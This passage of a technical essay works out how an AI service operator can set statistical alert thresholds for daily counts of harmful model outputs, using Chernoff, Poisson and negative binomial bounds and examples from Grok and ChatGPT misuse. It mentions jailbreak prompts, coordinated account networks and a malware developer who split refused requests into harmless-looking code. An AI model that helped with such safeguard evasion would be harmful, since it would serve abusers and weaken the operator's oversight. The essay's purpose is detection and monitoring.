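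Most of those replies would probably not count as harmful under an ordinary safety rule, since a single request for data analysis looks innocent. But someone seeking harmful outputs could organise accounts in the same way, and thousands of apparently separate users would then start and stop together.

OpenAI's threat reports describe smaller groups with more obviously harmful aims. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a Russian-speaking malware developer who worked on the same code from several accounts, and a group of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same narrow time windows. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that ran a fake dating agency, both by hand and with a chatbot. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that often asked for a specific number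 of short comments at a time.

By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 such networks. The reports are good evidence that coordinated misuse exists, but they don't give the number of harmful outputs per account or per network. Investigators also chose these cases because the accounts were connected, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all harmful outputs comes from connected accounts. And the reports mainly describe clusters of requests, not of harmful outputs. The malware developer's direct requests for malicious code were refused, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead, which a count of harmful outputs might miss entirely.

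Banning accounts reduces clustering, because a banned user can't add more harmful outputs. In the Grok data, if X had blocked each user immediately after their first confirmed case, and nobody had returned with another account, the total would have fallen from 1,526 cases to 839, each from a different user. Bans can also make a high count one day lead to a lower count the next, whereas a lasting common shift makes a high count more likely to be followed by another.

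The effect is weaker against organised groups. Anthropic found that the proxy services behind the campaigns replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Such a network can continue after a ban, while a lone user with one account may give up.

### Updates, news and seasons

A change to the model affects all users at once, even if they have no connection to each other. Zhao and colleagues found that in April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies in their dataset were toxic more often than the users' messages. The share of toxic replies then dropped sharply, which they attribute mainly to an update that OpenAI released on June 27.

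More recent updates have moved rates in both directions. Williams and colleagues measured hateful outputs at 11.4 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. At a million replies a day, the expected daily count would be 114, then 380, 178 and 390. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates for six of nine kinds of disallowed content rose and the other three fell, so some of the changes would cancel out in a combined count.

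Rates also changed between releases. Williams and colleagues compared each kind of misbehaviour's week-to-week variation under one model with its change from one model to the next. The median week-to-week variation was larger than the median change between adjacent releases, but the largest changes between releases were larger than the largest week-to-week variations.

The researchers caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so their data can't distinguish changes in what users asked from changes in how the model answered. This hardly matters for an operator setting an alert, because a new system prompt also affects many outputs at once.

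Sampling noise is a more serious complication. The study used about 200,000 conversations from roughly 14 weeks of GPT-5's deployment. If the weekly rates came from that sample, each week had around 14,000 conversations. Violent content occurred at 7.7 per 100,000 replies, so an average week would include about one case. Even if cases were independent, some weeks would have none and others three. Part of the weekly variation must therefore be noise, particularly for the rarer categories, and we can't tell from the comparison of medians how much of the variation has other causes. We can't use the samples to identify clusters of users either, because OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis.

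News and trends can change the requests users send. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok produced 311,762 images in nine days and then, after a post went viral, more than 4.4 million in the next nine. By the newspaper's conservative estimate, at least 41% of the later posts, about 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. xAI had introduced image editing shortly before, so the trend and the new feature both contributed. Independent requests with a steady expected count would almost never produce a fourteenfold increase from one nine-day period to the next.

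Most shifts are presumably much smaller. Williams and colleagues list world events, seasonal habits and new tools among the things that could change ChatGPT's traffic, but they don't measure the effect of each. An operator has to estimate those effects from the service's own counts.

### Comparing the variance with the mean

The simplest test is to divide the variance of a month of daily counts by their average. If requests arrive independently and conditions don't change, the ratio should be close to 1. If the requests were exactly the same every day, the ratio for the invented service would be about 0.82 (41/50).

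If harmful outputs occur independently, the variance-to-mean ratio of 30 daily counts exceeds 1.47 about 5% of the time, so 1.47 is a reasonable cut-off. With that cut-off, the test has about an 85% chance of detecting a true ratio of 2, but only about a 50% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5. A result near 1 therefore rules out strong overdispersion but not mild overdispersion.

Weekly patterns can also raise the ratio. Suppose the expected count is 54 on weekdays and 40 at weekends. The average is still 50, but the difference adds about 0.8 to the ratio even if all outputs are independent. The operator can correct for this by giving each day its own expected count, based on traffic volume and the day of the week. The ratio then becomes the average of (S_d − μ_d)²/μ_d, where S_d is the count on day d and μ_d is its expected count. The same correction works for known model updates. Correcting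 for every rise after the fact would be a mistake, because the test is meant to measure unexpected variation.

The size of the expected count matters too. If common shifts make μ vary with a standard deviation of 20%, the ratio is about 1 + 0.04μ:

| Average expected count | Variance divided by mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 201 |

A month of data is too little to detect such a shift for a harm that occurs once a day, and the shift hardly affects the variance anyway. But for a harm that occurs 5,000 times a day, the shift accounts for nearly all the variance. A ratio near 1 for a rare harm therefore doesn't imply that common harms behave the same way.

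Grading only a sample hides overdispersion for the same reason, although the clusters and shifts remain in the full traffic. If the operator grades a random tenth of all replies, the expected count of harmful outputs falls from 50 to 5 and the variance-to-mean ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, which is too close to 1 to tell apart with a month of data.

The operator can't tell from a high ratio alone what caused it, so the next step is to count how many harmful outputs each user received each day. The sum of the squares of these counts over the month, divided by the sum of the counts, gives the ratio that clustering by user would produce if users come and go at random. If 50 harmful outputs go to 50 different people, the result is 1. If 40 people receive one each and one person receives ten, it is (40 + 100)/50 = 2.8.

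If this calculation gives 2.8 and the daily totals also have a ratio of about 2.8, repeat users alone can explain the ratio. If the daily totals have a ratio of 6, something else is linking the outputs. A ratio well below 2.8 would suggest that the same heavy users return every day and receive similar numbers of harmful outputs, which adds little variation from day to day.

Weekly totals help to identify a lasting common shift. In the example where the expected daily count is 40 or 60, the variance-to-mean ratio for daily counts is 3. The ratio for weekly totals is also 3 if the expected count changes at random each day, but it is 15 if the expected count can change only at the start of each week. This comparison needs several months of data, since a month has only four full weeks.

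The calculation by user still treats coordinated accounts as independent. The operator can repeat it with other groupings, such as requests that contain the same jailbreak text or accounts that share a payment method. If the result rises from 2.8 to 6 when the operator groups requests by jailbreak text, copied prompts are a likely source of the extra variation.

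## Bounds for clustered requests and for risks that rise together

Suppose the 100 jailbreak attempts on the invented day come from only five users, who send 20 attempts each. Each user repeats one prompt, which has a 0.3 probability of working every time and otherwise never works. Every attempt still has a harm probability of 0.3, so the expected count stays at 50. But each user now adds either 0 or 20 harmful outputs, so the variance of the count rises from 41 to 440.

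The alert threshold of 79 is then far too low. On 13% of days, exactly three of the five prompts work, which brings the count to about 80, and on another 3%, four or five work. The count reaches 79 on about 11% of days, although the mean-only Chernoff bound on this probability is below 0.1%. The alert for unusually low counts, 26 or fewer, also goes off too often, because on 17% of days no prompt works and the count is usually about 20. Together, the two alerts go off on more than a quarter of all days, even though nothing has changed.

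### Dividing by the largest cluster

The simplest fix is to treat each cluster as a single unit. Suppose each cluster contains at most m requests and different clusters are independent, though requests within a cluster may depend on each other in any way. The number of harmful outputs from each cluster lies between 0 and m, so dividing it by m gives a number between 0 and 1.

As with severity weights, the Chernoff bound still applies to independent values in this range. The sum of the divided totals is S/m and its expected value is μ/m, so

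P(S ≥ k) = P(S/m ≥ k/m) ≤ exp(−μh/m).

Here h is the same as before, because dividing both k and μ by m doesn't change their ratio. Clustering weakens the bound only by dividing the exponent by m.

With m = 20, the bound first falls to 0.001 or less at k = 208. This is in effect 20 times the threshold for a service that expects 2.5 harmful outputs a day. Small counts vary a lot relative to their size, so the threshold is more than four times the expected count.

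The next table shows how the threshold changes as the 100 attempts come from fewer users, each with a prompt that either always works or never works.

| Users | Attempts per user | Standard deviation of the count | Exact threshold | Threshold from the cluster bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.4 | 72 | 79 |
| 20 | 5 | 11 | 87 | 120 |
| 5 | 20 | 21 | 122 | 208 |
| 1 | 100 | 46 | 134 | 496 |

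The cluster bound is safe in every row but becomes very loose, mainly because it allows for all 50 expected outputs to come in clusters of the largest size. On the five-user day, 20 of the 50 come from unconnected requests. An operator who knows this can give each cluster its own size in the derivation:

P(S ≥ k) ≤ exp(20(e^θ − 1) + 1.5(e^(20θ) − 1) − θk).

The first term covers the unconnected requests. In the second, 1.5 is the expected number of users whose prompt works, and each of them adds 20 harmful outputs. With the best θ, the threshold falls from 208 to 182. If the operator knows that exactly five users try such a prompt and that each succeeds with probability 0.3, the second term becomes five factors of 0.7 + 0.3e^(20θ), and the threshold falls to 127, close to the exact value of 122.

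Even the exact threshold of 122 is reached on only about 3% of days if the better jailbreak doubles each user's chance of success to 0.6. A tighter inequality can't fix this, because five yes-or-no results a day are too few to distinguish a 0.3 chance of success from 0.6 while keeping false alarms to 0.1% of days. All five prompts work by chance on 0.24% of ordinary days, which already exceeds that limit.

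If cluster size has no limit, the operator can use only Markov's inequality, which gives a threshold of 50,000. *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (Pelekis and Ramon, 2015) gives an example in which all the variables rise and fall together and Markov's bound is exact, so no better general bound exists.

### Links that overlap

Linked requests don't always fall into separate clusters, because one user may try several jailbreaks and several users may try the same one. If the operator merges all groups that share a member, a few busy users can join almost all the jailbreak attempts into one cluster.

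Janson (2002), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, handles such cases with a *dependency graph*. The graph has a dot for each request and a line between any two requests whose outcomes may be linked. Each request must be independent of all the requests it has no line to, taken together. Janson sorts the requests into groups that contain no linked pair, because the Chernoff derivation works within each group.

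Finding these groups is a graph colouring problem, in which each request gets a colour and linked requests must get different colours. Requests with the same colour form a group, and the smallest number of colours needed is the graph's *chromatic number*. The *fractional chromatic number*, χ*, can be smaller because it allows a request to be split between groups. Each group gets a weight, and the weights of the groups containing any given request must add up to at least 1. χ* is the smallest possible sum of all the group weights.

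Five requests linked in a ring need three colours, but their χ* is 2.5. The ring has five pairs of requests that are not neighbours, and each request is in two of those pairs. Giving each pair a weight of one half covers every request once, for a total weight of 5 × ½ = 2.5.

For 0/1 outputs, one form of Janson's theorem is

P(S ≥ μ + t) ≤ exp(−(V/χ*) φ(4t/(5V))), where φ(x) = (1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x.

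V is the sum of the separate variances p_i(1 − p_i). On the invented day it is 41, whether or not the attempts are linked. The function φ also appears in the mean-only Chernoff bound, where the exponent μh equals μφ(t/μ).

Equal clusters are a special case. If every cluster has m requests, put one request from each cluster into each of m groups. No group contains a linked pair, so m colours are enough, and fewer won't do if all the requests in a cluster are linked to each other. Now call the group totals G_1, …, G_m. Their sum S is also the average of mG_1, …, mG_m, and because the exponential function curves upwards, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:

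exp(θS) ≤ (exp(mθG_1) + … + exp(mθG_m))/m.

Each G_j is a sum of independent outputs, so the usual derivation applies with mθ in place of θ. If the groups have equal expected counts of μ/m, the result is exp(−μh/m), the same bound as dividing by the size of the largest cluster gives.

On the five-user day, each of the 20 groups can contain one attempt from each user, 50,000 ordinary requests and 500 borderline ones, which gives each group an expected count of 2.5. The general theorem gives a threshold of 233, somewhat worse than 208, because it includes a factor of 4/5 to allow for groups with unequal variances. These groups have equal variances, so the factor can be dropped, which lowers the threshold to 197. Janson's simpler theorem, which extends Hoeffding's inequality in the same way, gives 8,404.

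We can bound χ* without colouring a graph with a million dots because, as Janson notes, χ* is never more than one plus the largest number of links that any request has. Suppose no user sends more than 20 jailbreak attempts and no prompt is used more than 30 times. An attempt then has at most 19 links through its user and 29 through its prompt, so χ* is at most 49 and the threshold is 374.

*A Tail Bound for Read-k Families of Functions* (Gavinsky, Saks and colleagues, 2012) often gives a tighter bound when outcomes are linked by shared causes. Suppose each outcome depends on several independent causes, such as the user's skill and the quality of the prompt. If no cause affects more than m outcomes, the Chernoff exponent again shrinks by a factor of m, however the causes overlap. In the example, m is 30, the larger of the two limits, and the threshold is 254. With only two kinds of cause,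 a better colouring also needs just 30 colours, but that argument fails with three. The theorem applies even when outcomes have different probabilities of harm. The factor of m cannot be improved in general, because clusters of m outcomes that all succeed or fail together attain it.

The requirement that the causes be independent is hard to meet, since skilled users probably choose better prompts. *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness* (Saks, Srinivasan and Valieva, 2026) relaxes it by requiring independence only among limited numbers of causes. It uses products in place of the exponential score. If at least k requests receive harmful outputs, then every set of j requests chosen from those k receives only harmful outputs, so a high count implies a huge number of such sets. It is therefore enough to bound the probability that j randomly chosen requests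 all receive harmful outputs. A small random sample rarely contains many requests from the same cluster, so a few unusually large clusters weaken this bound less than they weaken the one in which m is the size of the largest cluster.

### Weak links and rare links

Every bound that uses only a dependency graph treats weak correlation the same as perfect correlation. Suppose the outcomes of two attempts by the same user have a correlation of only 0.1, rather than 1 as when a user's prompt always or never works. The variance of each user's total is then 20 × 0.21 × (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 12, instead of 84. The standard deviation of the daily count falls from 21 to 9, but the threshold from Janson's theorem stays at 233. Janson warns that the method can be wasteful when dependencies are weak.

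The method still has a practical justification. Zhang and Amini (2022) point out in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* that it is often much easier to determine whether two observations are linked than to measure how strongly. An operator can see that two requests share an account, but would need many days of data to estimate the correlation between their outcomes.

*Dependency-dependent Bounds for Sums of Dependent Random Variables* (Lampert, Ralaivola and Zimin, 2018) gives a bound that leaves out links weaker than a chosen strength γ, but adds a term that grows with γ and with the number of variables. The bound is useful for averages of moderately many quantities, but not for rare events among a million requests. For a threshold near 79 on the invented day, γ would have to be below about 2 in ten trillion to keep the extra term below 0.001.

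Janson's bound is also loose when only a few requests are linked, because χ* reduces the exponent for every request, linked or not. Zhang (2021), in *When Janson meets McDiarmid*, gives an example with nine variables of equal range, three of them linked and six independent. Janson's exponent is −2t²/27, in units of the squared range, and Zhang improves it to −2t²/20.25. But treating the three linked variables as one variable with three times the range and applying Hoeffding's ordinary inequality gives −2t²/15, which is better than both. When the links form separate clusters, as on the five-user day, the operator should use the clusters directly and use the graph only for overlapping links.

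### Counting users instead of outputs

The operator can avoid much of this difficulty by counting the users who received at least one harmful output. Each user then adds 0 or 1 to the total, however many attempts they make. If users are independent of each other, the original Chernoff bound applies unchanged.

If the ordinary and borderline requests on the five-user day all come from different people, the expected number of affected users is 20 from those requests plus 5 × 0.3 from the jailbreakers, or 21.5. The mean-only Chernoff bound gives a threshold of 41 users, which is less than twice the expected number. The cluster bound for outputs gave a threshold more than four times the expected number of outputs.

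The gain is largest when a problem affects many people. Suppose a faulty filter triples the probability of harm for every ordinary request, which adds 20 harmful outputs a day. The number of affected users then reaches 41 on about 55% of days. The number of outputs reaches its exact threshold of 122 on only 1.4% of days, because 20 more outputs are small compared with the variation the five users cause.

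The user count is nearly useless for detecting the better jailbreak, which raises the expected number of affected users only from 21.5 to 23. It also can't distinguish someone who received one harmful output from someone who received twenty. An operator can keep both counts and look for heavy users separately.

Users who copy the same jailbreak are still linked, as are accounts run by one organisation. The operator can count each such group once, but only if somebody has noticed the link. When each reply in a conversation changes the next request, the requests are linked in a different way, and a bound based on conditional probabilities is more suitable.

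### Links that make high counts less likely

If the operator bans each user immediately after their first harmful output, each user can produce at most one. The outputs are still dependent, but in a way that doesn't invalidate the bound. The daily count of harmful outputs then equals the number of affected users, so the threshold of 41 applies to it.

The Chernoff bound remains valid here because only one step of its derivation needs independence, and that step also works if the average of the product is at most the product of the averages. Dubhashi and Ranjan (1996), in *Balls and Bins*, prove that this inequality holds if the variables are *negatively associated*, which roughly means that when some are high, the others tend to be low. They also show that 0/1 variables are negatively associated if exactly one of them equals 1. The banned user's attempts take this form if we add an imaginary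 output that equals 1 when no attempt succeeds.

*Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* describes a weaker condition that is enough for the upper tail. For every set of requests, the probability that all of them receive harmful outputs must be at most the product of their harm probabilities. Under this condition, the bound also holds if the operator uses an overestimate of μ.

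Sampling replies for grading creates the same kind of dependence. If a grader reads exactly 100,000 different replies from the day's traffic, choosing one harmful reply leaves one fewer place in the sample for the others. The Chernoff bound still holds for the number of harmful replies in the sample.

### Risks that rise together

Clusters link a limited number of requests, but a model update or a change in the news can affect every request. Let F be a random factor with mean 1 and variance v that multiplies every harm probability on a given day. If F is 1.2, every request is 20% riskier than usual.

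Once F is fixed, the outputs are independent and the count is approximately Poisson with mean μF. As before, the variance of the day's total risk adds to that of the count:

variance of S = μ + vμ².

The first term comes from ordinary chance and the second from the common shift. They are equal when μ = 1/v, and above that point the shift contributes more. If daily risk has a standard deviation of 20%, v is 0.04 and the terms are equal at μ = 25 harmful outputs a day. With a standard deviation of 5%, they are equal at μ = 400.

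At μ = 50, the variance is 50 + 100 = 150. To find a threshold, the operator also needs the shape of the distribution of F. A common choice is the gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, because the count then follows a *negative binomial distribution*, which spreadsheets can calculate:

P(S = j) = [Γ(j + r)/(j! Γ(r))] × (r/(r + μ))^r × (μ/(r + μ))^j, with r = 1/v.

Γ is the gamma function. With μ = 50 and r = 25, the count reaches 79 on 1.8% of days, or about once every eight weeks. The exact threshold for α = 0.001 is 96.

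A Chernoff bound exists for this distribution too. For a fixed F, the derivation in terms of μ gives exp(μF(e^θ − 1)) as the average score. Averaging over the gamma distribution then gives

E[exp(θS)] = (1 − vμ(e^θ − 1))^(−1/v),

as long as vμ(e^θ − 1) is less than 1. Dividing by exp(θk) and choosing the best θ gives a threshold of 108. As with independent outputs, the exact calculation is tighter and just as easy.

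But the negative binomial threshold is guaranteed only if the model is right. If the expected count is instead 40 on half of days and 60 on the others, it has the same mean and variance as under the gamma distribution, but the threshold is only about 84. The negative binomial threshold is higher because the gamma distribution has a long upper tail, which allows for occasional days when risk is 70% above normal. A month of data isn't enough to tell which distribution is right that far into the tail.

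The value of v is also uncertain. The operator can estimate it from past counts as (variance − mean)/mean², which here gives (150 − 50)/2,500 = 0.04. If the variance of 150 comes from 30 days of counts, the long-run variance could plausibly be anywhere from 95 to 270, which corresponds to thresholds from about 85 to about 115.

Public health agencies face the same problem when they look for outbreaks in weekly numbers of infections. One method in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* estimates this week's expected count from the counts in several past years, allowing for trend and season, and sets its threshold using a negative binomial distribution. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* reports that such systems typically set the false-alarm probability at 0.005. *Applying cusum-based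 methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found that, for this mosquito-borne infection, a negative binomial method gave fewer false alarms than the alternatives at a given sensitivity but tended to detect outbreaks later.

The first of these methods estimates the expected count with a model in which the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean. This suits clusters better than common shifts. On the five-user day, the ratio of variance to mean is 440/50 = 8.8, and it stays at 8.8 if ten times as many users of every kind arrive. Under a common shift, the ratio grows with traffic. If an operator chooses the wrong form, a threshold that works well now can become a poor one as the service grows.

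### Why more traffic does not help

Independent variation averages out as a service grows, though more slowly when requests are clustered. If the number of users of every kind grows tenfold, the expected count rises to 500, and the cluster bound's threshold falls from 4.2 to 1.8 times the expected count.

A common shift doesn't average out, because all the requests on a given day share the same F. The standard deviation of the count, as a fraction of μ, is

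√(1/μ + v).

More traffic reduces 1/μ but leaves v alone. With v = 0.04, the fraction can never fall below 20%.

The next table compares services of different sizes, each with a gamma-distributed common shift of 20%. The third column gives the actual false-alarm probability if the operator overlooks the shift and uses the exact Poisson threshold.

| Expected count μ | Exact Poisson threshold | Real false-alarm probability | Negative binomial threshold |
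|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.0009 | 6 |
| 50 | 74 | 0.038 | 96 |
| 5,000 | 5,221 | 0.39 | about 8,680 |

The shift does not change the threshold for a harm that occurs once a day, but for one that occurs 5,000 times a day, the Poisson threshold gives a false alarm on nearly two days in five. The correct threshold in that case is 1.74 times the expected count, and this ratio does not fall below 1.73 however high traffic gets.

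This problem also occurs in factory quality control. In *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, Laney describes charts whose limits lie close to the average while the data points are "all over the place", particularly when the samples are very large. Engineers at Western Electric knew in the 1950s that variation between batches was the cause, and they used a chart for individual values instead.

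Hospital figures show how large the effect can be. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists 20 weeks of emergency department attendances, about 280,000 a week. On average, about 13,160 patients a week were not seen within four hours. If those cases were independent and the risk constant, the weekly number would have a standard deviation of about 115. The actual standard deviation is about 1,470, nearly 13 times as large. This corresponds to a common shift of about 11%, a small part of which comes from changes in attendance. A shift of that size puts the crossover 1/v at about 80 cases, far below the weekly average.

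To detect smaller increases in a common harm, the operator has to reduce v by explaining some of the variation. Suppose the operator adjusts the expected count for the day of the week, the model version and the volume of risky requests, and this cuts the unexplained shift from 20% to 10%. Then v falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the threshold for an expected count of 50 falls from 96 to about 80. For very large counts, the limit falls from 1.73 to about 1.34 times the expected count.

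## Setting an alert threshold for a fixed period

An operator can set an alert for the invented service in six steps:

1. Choose what to count. Here it is every harmful output that a careful grader confirms.
2. Choose the period, which here is one day.
3. Choose how many false alarms to accept. The invented operator accepts a probability of α = 0.001 per day.
4. Estimate the expected count and take an upper limit for it. Thirty past days averaging 50 give 52.6.
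5. Calculate the threshold. The mean-only Chernoff bound gives 82 and the exact Poisson tail gives 77. If past counts vary more than independence allows, the operator needs a higher threshold that allows for clusters or common shifts.
6. Decide who responds to an alert and what they do.

The operator should finish all six steps before looking at the counts to be compared with the threshold. Someone who has already seen a count of 80 can find reasons to set the threshold at 78, which would trigger an alert, or at 82, which would not.

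Suppose the operator knows μ is exactly 50 and uses the threshold of 79. Suppose also that the mix of requests varies from day to day, so the count is approximately Poisson.

### A day or a week?

Short periods are better for catching bursts, and long periods are better for catching small increases that last.

A weekly count has an expected value of 350. Seven daily tests at α = 0.001 together allow a false-alarm probability of 0.007, so the operator can run a single weekly test at α = 0.007. The weekly Chernoff threshold is then 411, which is 17% above the expected count, while the daily threshold is 58% above its expected count.

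If harmful outputs become 25% more common for a whole week, the weekly count has a 90% chance of reaching its threshold, while the chance that at least one of the seven daily counts reaches 79 is 16%. If harmful outputs instead double for a single day, the daily alert has a 99% chance of going off. The weekly alert has a 30% chance, and the operator may have to wait six days for it.

### The false-alarm budget

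If the operator runs the test daily with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or 31%.

Factories also get false alarms from repeated checks. The standard control chart raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average, which happens by chance about once in 370 checks. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a production line with 30 checks an hour, which would mean a false alarm every 12.3 hours of production. An operator who tests the count of harmful outputs hourly instead of daily, at the same α, will have 24 times as many false alarms.

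It is therefore easier to start from a yearly limit on the chance of any false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator can divide 0.05 by 365, which gives a daily α of about 0.00014 and raises the Chernoff threshold from 79 to 83.

Watching several categories produces more false alarms. With twenty categories, each tested daily at 0.001, the operator should expect about seven false alarms a year. Dividing α by twenty gives each category 0.00005, and the threshold for a category with an expected count of 50 becomes 85. This keeps the overall probability of a false alarm within α even if the categories rise and fall together, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Williams and colleagues divided their error budget among ten possible new kinds of misbehaviour for the same reason.

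An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, over 7,300 tests across all twenty categories, needs to raise the threshold by ten counts, to 89.

The 31% chance of a false alarm in a year at a threshold of 79 is an upper limit. For a Poisson count, the actual chance is about 3% at that threshold and about 9% at the exact threshold of 74.

### What the alert will miss

The Chernoff bound limits false alarms. It doesn't limit the chance of missing a real increase, which depends on the size of the increase:

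| Harm compared with normal | Expected count | Chance of an alert at 79 | Chance of an alert at 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 62.5 | 2% | 8% |
| 1.5 times | 75 | 34% | 56% |
| 1.75 times | 87.5 | 83% | 94% |
| 2 times | 100 | 99% | over 99% |

A threshold of 79 is good at catching a doubling of the normal level but poor at catching much smaller increases. An increase to 1.5 times the normal level triggers no alert on two days in three. If the increase lasts, the first alert takes three days on average and has a 94% chance of coming within a week.

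The lower-tail Chernoff bound guarantees that the count will reach 79 with at least 95% probability once the expected count is about 102. The true figure for a Poisson count is about 94, so the bound is again somewhat cautious. An operator who finds this expected count too high should change the period or what is counted, because lowering the threshold enough would cause too many false alarms.

An alert based on a single total works worst against a small campaign. Suppose one group obtains 15 harmful outputs in a day, all of which help with the same kind of fraud. The total is then about 65, a level that chance alone would reach or exceed about nine times a year. The alert has only a 3% chance of going off. If the group comes back every day, the alert will take a month on average to go off, and by then the extra 15 will have started to look like part of the normal level.

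### Splitting by category

Fifteen extra harmful outputs are much easier to detect among 5 than among 50. Suppose the usual 50 a day are spread evenly over ten categories of harm, so that fraud normally accounts for 5. The operator gives half of the daily false-alarm budget to the total and divides the other half among the categories. The threshold is then 81 for the total and 18 for each category.

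With the campaign under way, the fraud count has an 88% chance of reaching 18. However, the alert on the total becomes slightly less sensitive. If harm rises to 1.5 times its normal level in every category, the total reaches the threshold of 81 on 26% of days, compared with 34% for a threshold of 79. The operator should still keep the alert on the total, because an increase spread evenly over ten categories would set off any category alert on fewer than one day in a hundred.

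Epidemiologists also watch several geographic levels at once. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) describes a study of rabies in foxes in the German state of Hesse. The researchers ran the same test on each of 26 districts, on three larger administrative areas and on the whole state, and could identify the districts where an outbreak occurred in March 2000.

### Splitting by type of request

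On the invented day, the expected counts are 10 for ordinary requests, 10 for borderline ones and 30 for jailbreak attempts. If each type gets a third of the budget, the thresholds are 26, 26 and 55.

Suppose a faulty filter triples the harm probability of every ordinary request, with the day's mix of requests held fixed. The total number of harmful outputs has a 14% chance of reaching 79, while the number from ordinary requests has a 79% chance of reaching 26. For the better jailbreak, the chance of an alert rises from 59% to 87%.

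To do this, the operator needs a classifier that sorts requests by risk. The classifier will make mistakes, but some are easy to notice. If a new jailbreak looks like an ordinary request, the harmful outputs it produces count toward the ordinary total. On an average day, 16 extra harmful outputs are enough to bring that total to the threshold.

### Splitting by account

Splitting by account is the most sensitive option against a single persistent user. Suppose 100,000 people each send ten of the ordinary requests. Each person's expected count is 0.0001, and the chance that a given person receives two or more harmful outputs is about 5 in a billion. Over all 100,000 people, this adds up to 0.0005 a day. The operator can therefore investigate any of these accounts at its second harmful output and stay within the budget. (The Chernoff bound overstates the probability almost fourfold here and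 would require a third.)

In practice, alerts will be much more frequent than one every 2,000 days, because people who succeed once tend to try again, as many of the Grok users did. Few of these alerts should count as false alarms, since the operator is looking for repeated success.

A group that spreads its 15 harmful outputs over 15 accounts will not trigger this alert. The category count, or a count by shared prompt text or payment method, might still detect it.

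Splitting the count into smaller groups helps only up to a point, because smaller counts need proportionally higher thresholds. Alerts for very small groups therefore detect only changes concentrated within those groups. The expected count is also harder to estimate for a small group. *Signal detection of substance-related emergency department visits during UEFA EURO 2024*, a study of German hospitals during the football tournament, merged its age groups into broader ones because its detection method is more reliable with larger numbers.

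### Severe harms need a review of every case

Suppose one category covers serious help with chemical or biological weapons and has an expected count of 0.5 outputs a day. The Chernoff threshold at α = 0.001 is 5 outputs a day. If such outputs become twice as common, the daily count reaches 5 on fewer than one day in 250. Even a tenfold increase triggers the alert on only 56% of days. On any day without an alert, up to four people may have received the help they wanted.

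No choice of inequality will fix this. An alert on the count shows whether something has changed, but with harm this severe the operator needs to act even if nothing has. Shah and colleagues argue similarly that, for severe risks in general, developers can't put off deciding how to prevent harms until they have observed them in the real world.

The operator should therefore review every case. At 0.5 a day, there would be about 180 confirmed cases a year, which is a small workload compared with the harm one case could do. A count over a longer period is still useful for spotting a trend. Over thirty days, the expected count is 15 and the threshold is 32. If the rate doubled, the count would reach the threshold 38% of the time.

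Health agencies make the same distinction. Allévius and Höhle note that a single case of Ebola is a serious public health threat, while infections with *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, lead to action only when they occur in larger clusters.

### OpenAI's rates

We can use the rates that Williams and colleagues measured under GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to check which changes an alert would have caught. Suppose a grader labels one million GPT-5.4 replies and the operator uses the GPT-5.2 rates as the baseline, with α = 0.001 for each category. The table covers the six categories in which the rate rose.

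| Category | Expected from GPT-5.2 | Threshold | Expected under GPT-5.4 | Chance of an alert | Threshold with an upper limit for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 8 | 21 | 46 | over 99% | about 60 |
| Hate | 178 | 230 | 390 | over 99% | about 310 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 72 | 106 | 123 | 95% | about 160 |
| Sexual content | 887 | 1,000 | 1,102 | over 99% | about 1,150 |
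| Harassment | 560 | 651 | 634 | 25% | about 770 |
| Violence | 114 | 156 | 137 | 6% | about 220 |

Four of the six increases would probably set off an alert. Extremism is the clearest case in relative terms, since its expected count is more than twice the threshold. Harassment rose by 74 outputs, almost twice as many as extremism, but from a much higher baseline, and its expected count of 634 is still below the threshold. Using the exact Poisson threshold of about 636 instead would raise the chance of a harassment alert to just under half.

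Dividing α among all twenty categories in the study would raise the threshold for extremism from 21 to 24 and the threshold for sexual content involving minors from 106 to 113. The same four categories would still exceed their thresholds on average.

Uncertainty about the baseline matters far more. The GPT-5.2 rates come from about 200,000 conversations, so the extremism rate of 0.8 per 100,000 represents only about two cases. The 97.5% upper limit for a count of two is 7.2, or 36 cases per million replies. Using that limit as the baseline raises the threshold from 21 to about 60, above the expected count of 46. With upper limits for every category, as in the last column, only hate would still be likely to set off an alert.

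The increase in extremism may still be real. The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 32 cases in 700,000 conversations, compared with 2 cases in the baseline sample. If the two models had the same rate, a split this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. But an alert with a limit of 0.001 requires stronger evidence than that, and two past cases are too few to provide it. An operator who wants a sensitive alert for a rare harm needs a baseline sample at least as large as the sample being tested.

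### A billion replies

With a billion graded replies, chance variation is small relative to the expected count. The expected harassment count from GPT-5.2 is 560,000, and the Chernoff threshold is about 562,800, or 0.5% higher. For extremism, the expected count is 8,000 and the threshold is 8,335, or 4% higher.

Real rates vary too much from week to week for thresholds this close to the expected counts. If the underlying rates drifted with a standard deviation of only 5%, the harassment alert would go off in nearly half of all periods and the extremism alert in about one in five.

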